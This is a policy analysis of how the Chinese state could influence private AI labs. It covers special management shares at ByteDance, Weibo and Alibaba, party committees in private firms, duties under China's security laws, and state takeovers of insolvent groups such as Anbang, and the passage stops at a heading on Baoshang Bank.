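The state's director sits on the board of a subsidiary, and owning shares in a subsidiary gives the state no vote at the parent. TikTok (2024) described its ownership when it challenged the American law that required ByteDance to sell it. TikTok Inc., the American company, belongs to TikTok LLC, which belongs to TikTok Ltd., which belongs to ByteDance Ltd., a Cayman Islands company with no parent. In its *Emergency Motion for Injunction* (2024), TikTok says that global institutional investors own most of ByteDance Ltd. and that the Chinese government has no direct or indirect stake in it.

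TikTok had an obvious interest in saying this, but it was speaking to a court, and the registry data support its statement, showing ByteDance with 99 percent of the Beijing unit and the state investors with 1 percent. City AM's *Beijing takes stakes in ByteDance and Weibo domestic entities* also reported that the state had taken no stake in TikTok.

Other denials overstated TikTok's separation from the Beijing company. In October 2021 its head of public policy, Michael Beckerman, testified that TikTok had "no affiliation" with that company, as Senator Warner's office (2022) later pointed out. Neither company owns the other, but both belong to the same group. In July 2022 a congressional committee asked TikTok for documents showing that the Beijing unit had no ownership in or control over any TikTok entity, and it repeated the request that November in *Letter to TikTok Follow Up* (2022).

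A decision in Beijing about shared code could also affect ByteDance's products abroad. TikTok told the senators in 2022 that it had separated its app's code from that of Douyin, its Chinese sister app. But ByteDance's products still shared some server code, which stores data and recommends and moderates content. Wu could influence a decision about that code only by persuading ByteDance's managers, since his formal rights over content cover only its platforms in China.

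Sayari repeats press reports that the state bought the ByteDance share in response to the Trump administration's attempt to force a sale of TikTok's American business, and that it wanted to secure TikTok's algorithm. The dates give some reason to doubt this. The CAC had announced the special management share system in 2017, and Weibo sold the state the same kind of share in April 2020, four months before Trump's first order against TikTok. The dispute over TikTok may have sped up the purchase, but the licensing rules are enough to explain it. When ByteDance reached a deal in January 2026, it licensed the algorithm to a new, mainly American-owned company. *Letter to TikTok USDS* (2026), from Senator Markey's office, objects to the continuing relationship with ByteDance itself, which would exist even if the state did not hold 1 percent of a unit in Beijing.

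The share does weaken an offshore parent's control in one way, as Weibo's filing explains. Weibo's Cayman company owns no shares in Weimeng and controls it by contract. Four employees hold 99 percent, and they have signed over their votes, pledged their shares as security and granted an option to buy those shares. The state investor has signed none of these contracts, so Weibo cannot vote the last 1 percent, take it as security or force its sale. This matters because the companies that Weibo controls by contract brought in 85.9 percent of its revenue in 2025.

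### Would the share reach an AI lab?

ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent all have a state shareholder somewhere in the group and a team that trains leading models. But the documented rights do not mention models, and the state reportedly took its share at Alibaba to control Youku and UCWeb, not the cloud business that developed Qwen. At ByteDance, Wu's say over strategy and investment would extend to the Doubao models only if the Beijing company employed the researchers or owned their work. Even then, the group could move the researchers and their work to another subsidiary. Wu would have a say in such a move, but the charter lets the other directors outvote him on some matters. Xiaomi's link is weaker, since the state bought its stake in Yidian Zixun, a news app that Xiaomi partly owned at the time.

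Control over content could extend to AI, though. UCWeb developed the Quark browser, which Alibaba turned in 2025 into an AI assistant that runs on Qwen. A director with the right to review what a platform publishes could reasonably argue that this includes what its chatbot writes. That would affect how a company trains a model to answer political questions, but probably little else in its research.

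DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Z.ai and MiniMax are not among the known cases, but this is only weak evidence that the state holds no special management share in them, at least for the two that are not publicly traded. Corporate registries do not label these shares, so analysts look for clues such as a 1 percent holding, a state owner and a new director with no previous link to the company. ByteDance sold such a share in April 2021 without announcing it, and the press found out only in August. A small stake alone is little evidence of a special management share, since most of DeepSeek's new investors have no voting rights.

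The CAC also has less need for a share in a lab, because it already vets generative AI services before launch. If it wanted one, it could argue that a chatbot that comments on public affairs provides news and so falls under Article 6. It could also suggest the idea to a lab waiting for approval to list its shares. A person familiar with the Tiexue deal expected that every company would eventually have to accept such a share and that those who moved early would gain an advantage.

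A joint project would need different terms from ByteDance's, since a veto over the editor-in-chief would not help it. A veto over financing, like the one at Weibo, could keep foreign investors out of a lab. A veto over mergers or the transfer of model weights could stop a lab from joining a foreign project that Beijing disliked. Neither veto could make a lab join a joint project, because the state's director would still have to persuade the rest of the board.

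## What can party committees do inside private firms?

The state has a voting director at ByteDance because it bought shares, but the Party can have a presence in a company without shares, as long as some employees are party members. A party committee is the Party's organisation within a firm, and the smaller units are called branches or cells. In a state-owned firm, the committee discusses major decisions before the board does. In a private firm, it normally has no formal say over them, and there is little public evidence that one has ever overruled a private company's management. But it gives officials information about the firm and some authority over its staff.

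### Which firms must have one

Article 30 of the Party's constitution calls for a party organisation in any enterprise with three or more full Party members (English text in China Daily, 2023). Most small firms have fewer than three. About 6.6 percent of China's population belonged to the Party when MacroPolo, the Paulson Institute's former research arm, published *Party Committees in the Private Sector*. A firm with the same share of members would need about 45 employees to have three.

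An AI lab would reach that point sooner because it hires graduates. Nearly 60 million party members have at least a junior-college education, according to *CPC membership tops 101 mln as Party marks 105th anniversary* (2026). China has roughly 250 million people with that much education, so about one in four is a member. At that rate, a lab with 150 researchers would have more than 30 members, though people in their twenties are probably less likely to be members.

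The company also has a duty under state law. Article 18 of the *Company Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023) provides for party organisations in companies, in line with the Party's constitution, and requires the company to give them the necessary conditions for their activities. In practice this means things such as a room, working time and some money. The law sets no specific penalty for refusing.

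The securities regulator's revised governance code of 2018 also requires companies listed in mainland China to establish party organisations, according to the shareholder-advice firm Glass Lewis, but only state-controlled firms have to write party work into their articles of association. The code would apply to DeepSeek if it listed in Shanghai as planned.

### One decision in a state firm and in a private firm

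If a state-owned company wants to buy a chip designer, its managers first take a proposal to the party committee, which can support it, ask for changes or stop it. The board votes only after that. The committee's leading members often sit on the board as well, and the Party expects them to vote for the committee's position. Under Article 33 of the Party's constitution, committees in state firms "discuss and decide on major issues", and since 2024 Article 170 of the Company Law has given them a statutory basis for discussing major business matters.

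In a private company, the same proposal goes straight from the managers to the board. Article 33 gives the party organisation there a shorter list of tasks. It carries out the Party's policies, guides and oversees the firm's compliance with state law, and leads the trade union and the Communist Youth League. It also promotes unity among staff, protects the interests of everyone involved and helps the business develop.

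Of a party committee's functions, overseeing compliance comes closest to giving it power over the business. For example, a committee could object that a planned sale abroad would break export rules. To stop the sale, though, it would have to persuade the managers or report them to somebody who could block it.

The committee has firmer authority over Party members. They elect its secretary, but under Article 31 a higher party organisation, often that of the city district or industrial park, must approve the result. The secretary therefore answers to officials outside the company as well as to an employer. Members must carry out Party decisions or face discipline, up to expulsion. An expelled researcher would not automatically lose a job at a private lab, but could be shut out of a later career in government or at a state university.

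### The 2020 opinion on private business

In September 2020 the General Office of the Party's Central Committee issued an opinion meant to bring private business closer to the Party through "united front work", its effort to win over influential people outside its ranks. The official summary, China Daily's *CPC issues guidelines for strengthening united front work involving private sector*, explained that the private sector had grown, risks had increased, and businesspeople's values and interests had become more diverse. Bishop (2020), in *Cadres told to improve United Front work with private business*, translates one of the aims as a core group of businesspeople who are "dependable and usable in key moments".

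The opinion also told officials to "guide" private firms to improve their governance and explore a "modern enterprise system with Chinese characteristics", in the translation of CSIS's *Opinions on Strengthening the United Front Work of the Private Economy*. Xi had used almost the same phrase about state firms in 2016 to mean building the Party's leadership into corporate governance, so the drafters may have hoped that private firms would eventually work more like state firms. Jamestown Foundation's *The CCP's New Directives for United Front Work in Private Enterprises* interprets the opinion as a directive for party bodies to supervise private firms more closely and directly.

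However, words like "guide" and "explore" create no duty. The Private Economy Promotion Law, adopted nearly five years later, gave party organisations in private firms a political guidance role but no right to review decisions before the board does. That law was the obvious place to make such a review compulsory if the leadership had wanted to.

### How common they are

The official figures on party organisations in private firms are old. China Daily's *CPC members exceed 90 million* (2019) reports that nearly 1.59 million "non-public" enterprises, a category that includes foreign-owned ones, had party organisations at the end of 2018. The Party announced in mid-2026 that it had 5.43 million primary-level organisations of every kind at the end of 2025, but the English account of the announcement gives no figure for private firms.

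The percentages from that period differ widely. Chinascope, summarising a Xinhua report of June 2018, gives 73.1 percent of non-public enterprises. An official survey of 3,973 private firms, which MacroPolo considers more consistent than the Party's own figures, found party organisations in 48.3 percent in 2018, up from 35.6 percent in 2012. But China had 15.6 million private firms in 2018, and the 1.59 million with party organisations were only about 10 percent of that. The percentages are probably higher because the Party's figure leaves out most of the smallest firms and the survey reaches few of them.

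A 2019 report found that 92.4 percent of China's 500 biggest private companies had a party organisation, which is the best guide to the share among large technology groups. MacroPolo also found that the number of these 500 companies taking part in national strategies such as the Belt and Road Initiative rose from 384 in 2015 to 471 in 2019. Other pressures probably explain most of this increase, despite Beijing's wish to credit the party committees, because the share of companies with committees held steady at 92 to 93 percent.

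### What private firms wrote into their charters

A company can give its Party committee more power than the law requires by amending its articles of association. Lin and Milhaupt (2021), in *Party Building or Noisy Signaling*, searched the disclosures of all 3,446 non-financial companies listed in Shanghai and Shenzhen for such amendments made from 2015 to 2018. During that period, the Party was telling state firms to write it into their articles, and they had model clauses to follow. Nobody had asked private firms to do this, but 143 of 2,438 (5.87 percent) did.

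The table shows what the adopting companies chose. Its percentages for private firms rest on 145 companies because the paper's counts differ slightly.

| Clause | Private adopters (%) | State-owned adopters (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The company sets up a party committee | 98.6 | 99.7 |
| The company pays for party activities | 80.0 | 90.3 |
| The board consults the committee before major decisions | 36.6 | 74.4 |
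| Managers consult the committee before major decisions | 13.8 | 41.4 |
| The Party may nominate directors and managers | 22.8 | 65.9 |
| One person is both chairman and party secretary | 4.8 | 34.3 |

Most private adopters chose clauses that constrained them little. About 53 companies, roughly 2 percent of the private companies in the sample, promised that the board would consult the party committee first.

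Lin and Milhaupt interpret private firms' adoption of Party clauses mainly as a signal of loyalty to the Party. Companies with a former official as a director or chief executive were 2.6 to 2.9 percentage points more likely to adopt them, a large difference given that fewer than 6 percent of private firms did so. But the connection had only a weak effect on which clauses the companies chose, which is why Lin and Milhaupt call the signal noisy. If officials had been dictating the changes, the firms closest to them would probably have accepted more of the intrusive clauses.

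The study also found that the Party had trouble getting its way in state-owned companies. About 13 percent of central state firms and 9 percent of local ones had not adopted any of the clauses by the end of 2018. At Tianjin Real Estate Development, the proposal failed in January 2017 because it fell short of the required two-thirds of shareholder votes. The state's shareholding agency then temporarily halted such votes at companies where the state owned less than two-thirds, and the Tianjin proposal passed in May.

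This is good evidence about formal power, but it has limits for AI labs. The sample leaves out companies listed only abroad or in Hong Kong, such as Tencent, and unlisted companies, such as ByteDance. It also ends a year before the leadership first publicly called on private firms to set up party committees. Large private firms in the sample chose clauses much as state firms did, so Alibaba or ByteDance might have accepted more than the average private company did. Lin and Milhaupt warn against dismissing the policy as empty rhetoric.

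### ByteDance in 2018

The best-known test of whether party committees give the orders in private firms came at ByteDance. The company set up a party committee in 2017, and the committee's secretary, Zhang Fuping, was also the company's editor-in-chief. According to a 2020 court filing by the US government, ByteDance's Beijing headquarters had more than 100 party members. If a committee could control any part of a private company, it should have been able to control ByteDance's content.

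Regulators were unhappy with that content anyway. In December 2017 Beijing's internet regulator summoned managers of Toutiao, ByteDance's news app, and made them suspend parts of the app for a day. Days later Toutiao advertised for 2,000 content reviewers and said it preferred party members. In April 2018 app stores removed Toutiao for three weeks on official orders, and the broadcasting regulator permanently closed Neihan Duanzi, ByteDance's joke-sharing app.

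ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, published an apology the next day. He wrote that the app's content had been out of step with core socialist values, and he promised to expand the review team from 6,000 to 10,000 people, give official media more prominence and strengthen party work inside the company.

The orders on record came from regulators, who could suspend or close an app. The public record does not show the party committee ordering the apology or the hiring. The committee had been in place for months while the regulators' complaints built up, and Zhang later offered them a stronger one, among other concessions. Officials or the committee's secretary may have helped write the letter, which is full of party vocabulary. But the company had just lost one app and feared for another, so it had reason to write that way without being told.

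Yintao Yu, who ran engineering for ByteDance's American operations, described a far more powerful committee in a 2023 lawsuit over his dismissal. He claimed that a party unit inside the company guided its promotion of communist values and had access to all its data, including data on American users. ByteDance denied this, and no court has upheld it. Yu had a financial interest in the case and had left the company in 2018, so his claim is weak evidence on its own.

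### Alibaba and the officials from Hangzhou

Alibaba has had a party committee since 2008. By 2017 it reportedly had about 7,000 members in some 200 branches. For years its secretary was Shao Xiaofeng, a senior executive who had come to the company from the Hangzhou police. Jack Ma, who is also a party member, still criticised China's financial regulators in a speech in October 2020, days before they halted Ant's listing. Officials used the securities and antitrust regulators to discipline the group, rather than relying on the committee.

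In September 2019 Hangzhou's government announced it would send 100 officials to 100 local companies, including Alibaba and the carmaker Geely, as "government affairs representatives". They were to pass on information and help the companies with problems such as stalled projects. Alibaba said its representative would act as a bridge and not interfere in its operations. These officials worked for the city and had no seat on the board or the party committee. The city would have had less reason to send them if party committees already kept it well informed.

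### Command, or information and loyalty?

In one account, party committees are the lowest level of a chain of command, so Beijing can issue an instruction and expect the committee's secretary to carry it out inside the firm. In a competing account, they pass information up and political messages down, and give owners a way to show loyalty.

The rules give the first account some support, because a higher party body approves the secretary and members owe obedience. Overlapping jobs also support it, since the same man at ByteDance could carry a party instruction into the newsroom as editor-in-chief, though he would have been using the authority the company gave him. But the constitution's list of tasks, the charter study and the events at ByteDance and Alibaba all fit the second account better. Committees could still matter more than outsiders can see, because the Party does not publish their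 discussions, and a manager who expects an objection may drop a plan before anyone raises it. MacroPolo concluded that the committees' effect on corporate strategy remained unclear, and little better evidence has emerged since.

In a joint project, a lab's party committee would probably be more useful to Beijing for the information it passed on than for the orders it gave. A party secretary on the staff could tell officials whether the lab's best researchers were really working on the project. The committee could also press party members to volunteer. It could not sign a contract for the lab, transfer its models or give orders to employees outside the Party. Beijing would have to do those things through the owners, or through regulators and their informal instructions.

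Foreign partners might see the committee itself as a problem. In a survey that MacroPolo cites, only 3 percent of foreign investors thought the Party had a clear and accountable role in listed Chinese companies. Under Article 30, three Party members among a project's Chinese researchers would be enough to form a branch. The founding states could ask Beijing to agree that no branch would be formed, but those members would still be subject to Party discipline.

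## Do China's security laws oblige companies to cooperate?

China's security laws apply to every company and citizen, whereas a party committee has authority only over Party members. Companies must help intelligence and police agencies when those agencies act lawfully, and none is publicly known to have refused and continued to operate normally in China. Officials can use these laws to obtain information, access and technical help, but not to take ownership of an AI lab.

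### What the laws require

The best-known provision is Article 7 of the National People's Congress' *National Intelligence Law of the People's Republic* (2017). It requires any organisation or citizen to "support, assist and cooperate with" state intelligence work in accordance with the law, and to keep secret whatever they learn about it. Article 14 allows the state security organs and the intelligence units of the police and the armed forces to require "necessary support, assistance and cooperation".

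Article 16 lets officers with the right papers enter restricted premises, question people, and examine or collect files and other items. Under Article 17, they may requisition vehicles, communications equipment and buildings, which they must return and pay for. Anyone who obstructs them risks a warning or up to 15 days' detention under Article 28, or prosecution if the obstruction is a crime. Officers may also recommend that the person's employer discipline them.

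Article 8 requires intelligence work to follow the law, respect human rights and protect the lawful interests of individuals and organisations. Article 19 forbids officers to exceed their powers or leak trade secrets, and Article 25 provides for compensation to those who lose property by helping.

Three other laws impose narrower duties. The Counter-Espionage Law of 2014 already required organisations to provide information during espionage investigations, according to China Justice Observer (2020), a website on Chinese law. Article 41 of the revised law also requires telecoms, internet and delivery companies to support these investigations (China Daily, *Counterespionage Law of the People's Republic of China*, 2023).

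Article 30 of the Cybersecurity Law obliges "network operators" to give the police and state security agencies technical support when those agencies lawfully protect national security or investigate crimes. CSET's *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2026) is a Georgetown University translation of the version in force since January 2026. Network operators include anyone who owns or manages a network or provides services through one, and therefore every AI lab.

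Article 35 of the Data Security Law, which took effect in 2021, requires companies to cooperate when officials need data for the same purposes. Officials must first go through a strict approval procedure.

| Law | Who must help | With what | Penalty for refusing |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Intelligence Law | Any organisation or citizen | Intelligence work | None stated, but up to 15 days' detention for obstruction |
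| Counter-Espionage Law | Anyone with relevant information | Espionage investigations | For refusing to provide data, a fine under the Data Security Law |
| Cybersecurity Law | Network operators | Technical support for the police and state security | Fine of 50,000 to 500,000 yuan |
| Data Security Law | Anyone who holds the data | Data for national security or criminal cases | Fine of 50,000 to 500,000 yuan |

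The fine in the Cybersecurity Law comes from its 2016 version. CSET's translation of the amended law leaves it out, apparently by mistake. The amending decision, translated in Geopolitechs' *After Ten Years, China Amended its Cybersecurity Law*, moved only one item of the old penalty article, the one on failing to remove banned content, and did not repeal the rest.

Even the largest of these fines, about $74,000, would be trivial for a company as valuable as DeepSeek. Its managers would have more reason to fear detention, or trouble with the regulators who must approve its products and its share listing.

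### Does cooperation include spying?

None of these provisions mentions backdoors (hidden routes into a network) or explicitly requires companies to spy on their customers, but lawyers disagree about whether the general duty to support intelligence work covers either.

Tanner (2017), in *Beijing's New National Intelligence Law*, argues that the drafters were shifting companies' duties from intelligence "defense" to "offense". The Counter-Espionage Law had required companies to help catch spies, while the new law required them to help China gather intelligence. The new law does not define "intelligence work", but Article 2 ties the term to Xi's broad concept of national security, which includes economic and technological matters, so almost any subject could qualify. Tanner contrasts this with Executive Order 12333, which sets the main American rules on intelligence collection and contains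 detailed definitions and prohibitions.

Gu Bin, a legal scholar at Beijing Foreign Studies University, argued in the Financial Times that the National Intelligence Law is defensive. He wrote that Article 7 was "often misunderstood" and that Western fears of Party influence over companies were "overblown", according to The Diplomat's *The Real Danger of China's National Intelligence Law* (2019). The article responds that calls on ordinary Chinese citizens to defend the state against unspecified threats have a bloody history. That history is a good reason to fear the law, but it doesn't show what Article 7 requires.

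Tanner has the better reading of the law's scope. Article 10 lets the agencies use whatever methods they need at home and abroad, and Article 2 covers intelligence for major national decisions. Gu has some support in Article 11, which directs the agencies to collect information about acts by foreigners, or with foreign backing, that endanger China's security. "Offense" is still a strong word for this law, since it lets officers demand help but does not tell companies to gather intelligence on their own initiative.

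American officials have claimed more than the law's text supports. In January 2019 the FBI's director, Christopher Wray, said that the Cybersecurity Law obliged Huawei and other Chinese companies to give the government access to their data, according to CNAS's *We Can't Tell if Chinese Firms Work for the Party* (2019). In February Vice President Mike Pence told the Munich Security Conference that Chinese law required telecoms companies to give Beijing access to any data touching their networks or equipment. Article 30 requires technical support for particular lawful activities, which is narrower than standing access to all data. The Cybersecurity Law also applies only to networks in mainland China.

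A journalist asked foreign ministry spokesman Geng Shuang about Pence's claim (Chinese Foreign Ministry, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Geng Shuang's Regular Press Conference on February 18, 2019*, 2019). Geng replied that the intelligence law requires the agencies, as well as companies and citizens, to act lawfully (Global Times, *Beijing urges US to objectively view intelligence laws*, 2019). His reply is accurate, but this requirement offers companies little protection if the agencies themselves decide which requests are lawful.

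### The Huawei declaration

Huawei, China's largest maker of telecoms equipment, needed a more detailed defence because several governments were considering whether to allow its equipment into their networks. In May 2018 it gave the US Federal Communications Commission a 37-page declaration by lawyers at Zhong Lun, a Chinese law firm. In the Financial Times article *Is Huawei compelled by Chinese law to help with espionage?*, Yang (2019) tested four of the declaration's claims against the views of other lawyers and analysts.

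- No law empowers the authorities to make Huawei install backdoors.
- Chinese law protects the legitimate interests of businesses.
- The National Intelligence Law does not reach Huawei's subsidiaries and employees outside China.
- The authorities may demand help with counter-terrorism and counter-espionage only for clear and specific goals.

The claim about backdoors has some basis in the statutes. They give no express power to require backdoors, and Article 24 of the Cybersecurity Law forbids providers to install malicious programs. But Article 15 of the National Intelligence Law lets the agencies carry out technical surveillance after strict approval. Officers could argue that a company opening its network to them was assisting lawful work, not installing malware. Lester Ross, a partner at the law firm WilmerHale in Beijing, told Yang that Huawei's argument was "disingenuous" because it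 avoided the larger question of how the company must cooperate.

The fullest critique came from Donald Clarke, a specialist in Chinese law at George Washington University, who published a paper on the declaration in March 2019. A blog post, *Huawei* (2019), reproduces his note saying that he did not find the declaration convincing. According to Wccftech's *US Legal Expert*, he concluded that China could still force Huawei to build a backdoor. Clarke also questioned whether Chinese law constrains the government in such matters. If it does not, the lack of an express power to order backdoors would not protect companies. Another legal scholar, Jacques deLisle of the University of Pennsylvania, however, submitted a statement that, by Clarke's own account, largely supported Huawei.

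Huawei also relied on a review of the declaration by Clifford Chance, a London law firm. According to Yang, the firm thought the declaration gave "a sound analysis" but said it was not authorised to advise on Chinese law. *Lawfare by proxy*, from the Czech China research project Sinopsis, points out that a Huawei executive in Poland nevertheless called such material "independent legal opinions". It also questions Zhong Lun's independence because Zhong Lun's managing partner is its deputy Party secretary. The Party post is weak evidence against the legal reasoning, since Party organisations are common in large private businesses. It matters more that Zhong Lun was working for Huawei, and that the declaration addresses what statutes authorise, not what officials can get away with.

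### Subsidiaries and staff abroad

The declaration's claim about foreign subsidiaries matters to any lab with offices or servers outside China. The Swedish law firm Mannheimer Swartling reaches nearly the opposite conclusion in *Applicability of Chinese National Intelligence Law to Chinese and non-Chinese Entities* (2019). The firm notes that the Cybersecurity Law is expressly limited to China's territory, while the National Intelligence Law has no such limit. It then describes three ways the intelligence law could affect a Chinese group's subsidiary abroad.

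Beijing could claim that the law applies directly to the subsidiary, on the grounds that the whole group has Chinese nationality. It could approach Chinese citizens on the subsidiary's staff, whose legal duties still apply abroad. Or it could tell the Chinese parent to use its ordinary powers as owner, for example to give the subsidiary instructions or replace its managers. This last route is the most convincing, because it works even if foreign courts reject the claim that Chinese law applies on their territory.

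Mannheimer Swartling warns that it worked from an English translation and applied public international law, and did not interpret the statute as a Chinese court would. The Chinese government's public position is also more modest. In March 2019 Zhang Yesui, a vice-minister of foreign affairs, said that China "asks companies to strictly abide by local laws" when they operate abroad. Paul Haswell, a lawyer in Hong Kong interviewed by Yang, called the issue "a red herring" because a company that refuses a request from the state will face consequences regardless of the law.

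On the same reading, a foreign company's Chinese subsidiary has to comply, but its parent does not. Mannheimer Swartling bases a company's nationality mainly on where it has its headquarters or does most of its business. A parent registered in the Cayman Islands, like those of Moonshot AI and ByteDance, would therefore probably count as Chinese if its managers run it from Beijing.

A smaller disagreement is about which bodies the law covers. The draft of May 2017 listed "enterprises" among those with a duty to help, but the final text has only "organisations" and "citizens". Tanner interprets the deletion as a concession, though one of doubtful practical value. Carlsson (2025), in *Kinas underrättelselag*, a Swedish brief on the law, agrees with Mannheimer Swartling that the drafters chose a catch-all term. Their reading is more plausible, because a company is an organisation in ordinary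 usage and other Chinese laws use the word as broadly.

Officials can also pressure people whom the law does not cover. Carlsson notes that someone abroad, whatever their passport, may have relatives or property in China that officials can threaten. Changing nationality may not protect them. Chinese authorities claim that Gui Minhai, a Swedish citizen in their custody, has resumed his Chinese citizenship.

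### Could a company refuse or appeal?

A company's best textual argument for refusing is that Article 7 requires help "in accordance with the law", which implies that it need not help with an unlawful request. But the statute never expressly lets anyone refuse, and it doesn't define "obstruct", so officers could treat a refusal as obstruction and use Article 28. Tanner notes that China's criminal procedure gives people no right to silence under questioning, although it is unclear whether that rule extends to intelligence work. Companies can't make the same argument under the other three laws, because refusal itself is illegal.

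A company that complied under protest would have trouble finding anyone to hear its complaint. Article 27 lets individuals and organisations report abuses by the agencies or make an accusation (*konggao*) to the authorities. One rough English translation renders *konggao* as "sue for", which suggests a right to go to court, but the rest of the article describes how the body that receives the accusation should investigate. Tanner suspects that companies may only be able to complain to the agencies themselves, and he finds no procedure for suspending an improper demand while a complaint is pending.

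Companies have little more recourse in the ordinary courts. The Supreme People's Court has barred administrative lawsuits over anything the police or state security agencies do under the express authority of the Criminal Procedure Law. Article 65 of the Private Economy Promotion Law lets owners sue over coercive measures, but a request for files or an engineer's help may not count as one.

Wang Congwei, of the Beijing Jingshi law firm, told Yang that Huawei "cannot refuse". A partner at another Chinese firm, who asked not to be named, knew of no case in which a company had refused and said companies in China had no way to challenge a demand in court. The Bingham Centre, a British institute that studies the rule of law, makes the same point but relies on that anonymous lawyer, so it adds no independent evidence.

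A Zhong Lun spokesperson replied that such cases are rare in China, so the lack of a published precedent is normal. That is partly fair. Article 7 obliges companies to keep these requests secret, so the public would be unlikely to hear if a company refused a request, negotiated it down or answered it slowly. Company lawyers probably do negotiate or delay some requests. But a company that can only rely on an official's willingness to compromise has no right to refuse.

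American companies must answer similar demands, but they can contest them in open court. When the US Department of Justice demanded customer data that Microsoft stored in Dublin, Microsoft won on appeal. Congress then changed the law to require companies to hand over such data.

### What happens in practice

The best-documented case predates the National Intelligence Law by twelve years. The Chinese journalist Shi Tao received a ten-year prison sentence in 2005 after Yahoo, an American company, gave the authorities information about his emails. Officials therefore did not need Article 7 of the law to get a foreign company's help.

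This supports an argument by Jeremy Daum, an American lawyer who founded the translation site China Law Translate. He thinks the wording of Article 7 matters much less than its critics claim, because Chinese officials could press a company to cooperate with or without it. Carlsson similarly writes that the law confirmed existing practice, and that companies find it hard to resist because of basic power relations and custom, which no statute created. *China's intelligence law and the country's future intelligence competitions*, a paper from an academic workshop published by Canada's intelligence service, also treats the law as codifying what the agencies already did. The paper does not give the service's formal findings.

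The US government puts more weight on the statutes. The American counterintelligence centre, NCSC (2023), warned that China's recent laws give the government "expanded legal grounds" for accessing and controlling data that US companies hold in China, and that they "may" compel those companies' Chinese employees to assist intelligence efforts. This is compatible with Daum's view, because a clear legal duty makes it easier for an officer to ask and harder for a junior employee to refuse, even if the officer could have got the same result without it.

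Outsiders know little about how often security officers ask companies for help. A US congressional investigation of Huawei and its rival ZTE in 2012 found that the two companies could be made to help Chinese intelligence, but did not conclude that any breach of national security had occurred. Proof would also be missing if companies had complied and kept it secret, so its absence is weak evidence either way.

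The law has had a more visible effect outside China. *How China's Intelligence Law Backfired* (2024), an opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, argues that countries targeted by Chinese espionage responded by scrutinising Chinese citizens and companies in general. It exaggerates the law by describing Article 7 as an announcement that Beijing would compel them to steal secrets. But many people share that impression, and it can hurt a Chinese lab abroad even if it is wrong, because foreign customers and governments may turn the lab away before any intelligence officer has asked it for anything.

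### What officials could obtain from an AI lab

For an AI lab, the most important power is the power to examine and collect files. Article 16 of the National Intelligence Law covers files, materials and articles, so officers could probably use it to obtain a lab's code, model weights or user records for an intelligence task. They could also ask the lab's engineers to explain a model or run it for them. Article 22 requires the agencies to use science and technology to sift and analyse intelligence, and language models are well suited to this work. Article 12 allows the agencies to commission work from organisations, so a lab could also take on such tasks by agreement.

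In a joint project, these powers could extend to other countries' secrets. If a foreign partner shared unreleased weights with a Chinese lab, officers could demand a copy, and Article 7 would forbid the lab to tell its partner. A contract requiring the lab to disclose such demands would not solve this, because honouring it would break Chinese law. The partners could keep their most valuable files on servers outside China and limit who has access, but Chinese researchers with access would still have the same duty to help.

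The same laws could make it harder for partners to inspect a Chinese lab. The Counter-Espionage Law provides for exit bans, and since its 2023 revision it has covered any documents or data related to national security and interests, without defining those interests. Carlsson expects this broad scope to discourage thorough background checks on Chinese companies and to make those companies wary of foreign employees who might see sensitive information. Beijing could remove much of this risk for a project it had joined by approving the exchanges in advance. A lab that worked with foreigners on its own initiative would not have that protection.

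A duty to cooperate does not change who owns a lab. If officers copied its weights, the founder would keep the same shares, and the company would keep its patents and copyright. Article 19 would bar the officers from leaking the lab's trade secrets to a competitor or a foreign partner.

The duties also do not give Beijing a lawful way to assign a lab to a research programme. "Intelligence work" can be interpreted very broadly, but training models jointly with other countries would be a strange example of it. Beijing could use these laws to find out what a lab has and to get its help with an intelligence task. It would need the owners' consent or a different law to transfer the lab's shares or intellectual property to a joint project.

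## What happened when the state took over troubled private groups?

Between 2018 and 2022, Chinese authorities replaced the managers and controlling owners of the insurer Anbang, the regional lender Baoshang Bank, the airline conglomerate HNA and the chip group Tsinghua Unigroup. Each case took one to two years. Officials could do this without expropriating and compensating the owners because all four groups could not pay their debts. They could not use the same method to take over a solvent AI lab.

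### Two legal routes

In a regulatory takeover (*jieguan*), a regulator runs a financial company for a limited time under the law for its sector. According to Xinhua Silk Road's summary, the Insurance Law allows this only if the insurer is insolvent, or if illegal activities hurt the public interest and threaten its solvency. The Commercial Bank Law requires an actual or likely credit crisis that seriously affects depositors. Under both laws, a takeover can last at most two years and leaves the company's debts unchanged. It replaces the managers but not the shareholders, so officials who want new owners need a further step, such as bringing in capital that dilutes the old shares.

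Companies in any industry can go through court-led reorganisation under the Enterprise Bankruptcy Law. When a company cannot pay a debt that is due, the company or a creditor may ask a court to start the process. The court appoints an administrator, who takes charge of the company's property, accounts and official seals. Article 24 lets the court choose a law firm, an accounting firm or a "liquidation group" of people from government departments as administrator. The courts chose liquidation groups for HNA and Unigroup.

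The administrator then looks for investors and drafts a plan, normally within six months. Creditors vote on it in classes, and shareholders vote if it changes their stakes. If one class objects, the court can still approve the plan under certain conditions.

### Anbang

Wu Xiaohui founded Anbang in 2004 to sell car insurance. From 2014 it sold high-yield investment products in the form of life insurance and used the proceeds as security for loans. It spent about 130 billion yuan abroad, including $1.95 billion on New York's Waldorf Astoria hotel, according to Caixin's *How China’s Regulators Dismantled a Financial Empire* (2020). Many of the products came due within a few years, but the money was in hotels and shareholdings that were hard to sell quickly.

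The insurance regulator had inspectors inside Anbang from June 2017. On 23 February 2018 it took over the company for a year, with a working group that included the central bank, and disclosed that Wu faced charges for economic crimes. The regulator said Anbang would remain a private insurer. But four months later it approved the transfer of 98.23 percent of the company to the China Insurance Security Fund, the state fund that protects policyholders, according to *China nationalises troubled insurer Anbang* (Hastings 2018). The fund had put in 60.8 billion yuan. By the end of June, Anbang's liabilities exceeded its assets by 82.8 billion yuan.

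The regulator sent in 28 people, who needed almost a year to work out what the group owned. They found more than 300 affiliated companies and 8,000 bank accounts. Wu had spent 40 million yuan on renting offices and hiring people to pose as the staff of Anbang's shareholders when inspectors visited. Many assets were in his name or those of his associates, so the team had to go to court to recover them.

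The regulator extended the takeover for a second year. A new company, Dajia Insurance Group, received four core businesses and about 700 billion yuan of policies, which the team swapped for longer-term ones. The old Anbang kept almost 800 billion yuan of policies, and the team sold assets and borrowed from banks to pay them as they fell due. The takeover ended on 22 February 2020, just within the two-year limit. That September, Caixin's *Anbang to Disband and Liquidate as Restructuring Ends* (2020) reported that the old company would apply to be dissolved. Wu had received an 18-year prison sentence in May 2018 for fundraising fraud and embezzlement.

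The state meant to sell much of Dajia. In early 2020, people close to the working group expected a private company, a state-owned company and a foreign investor to each take a stake of about 20 percent, leaving the fund with a third.

### Baoshang Bank

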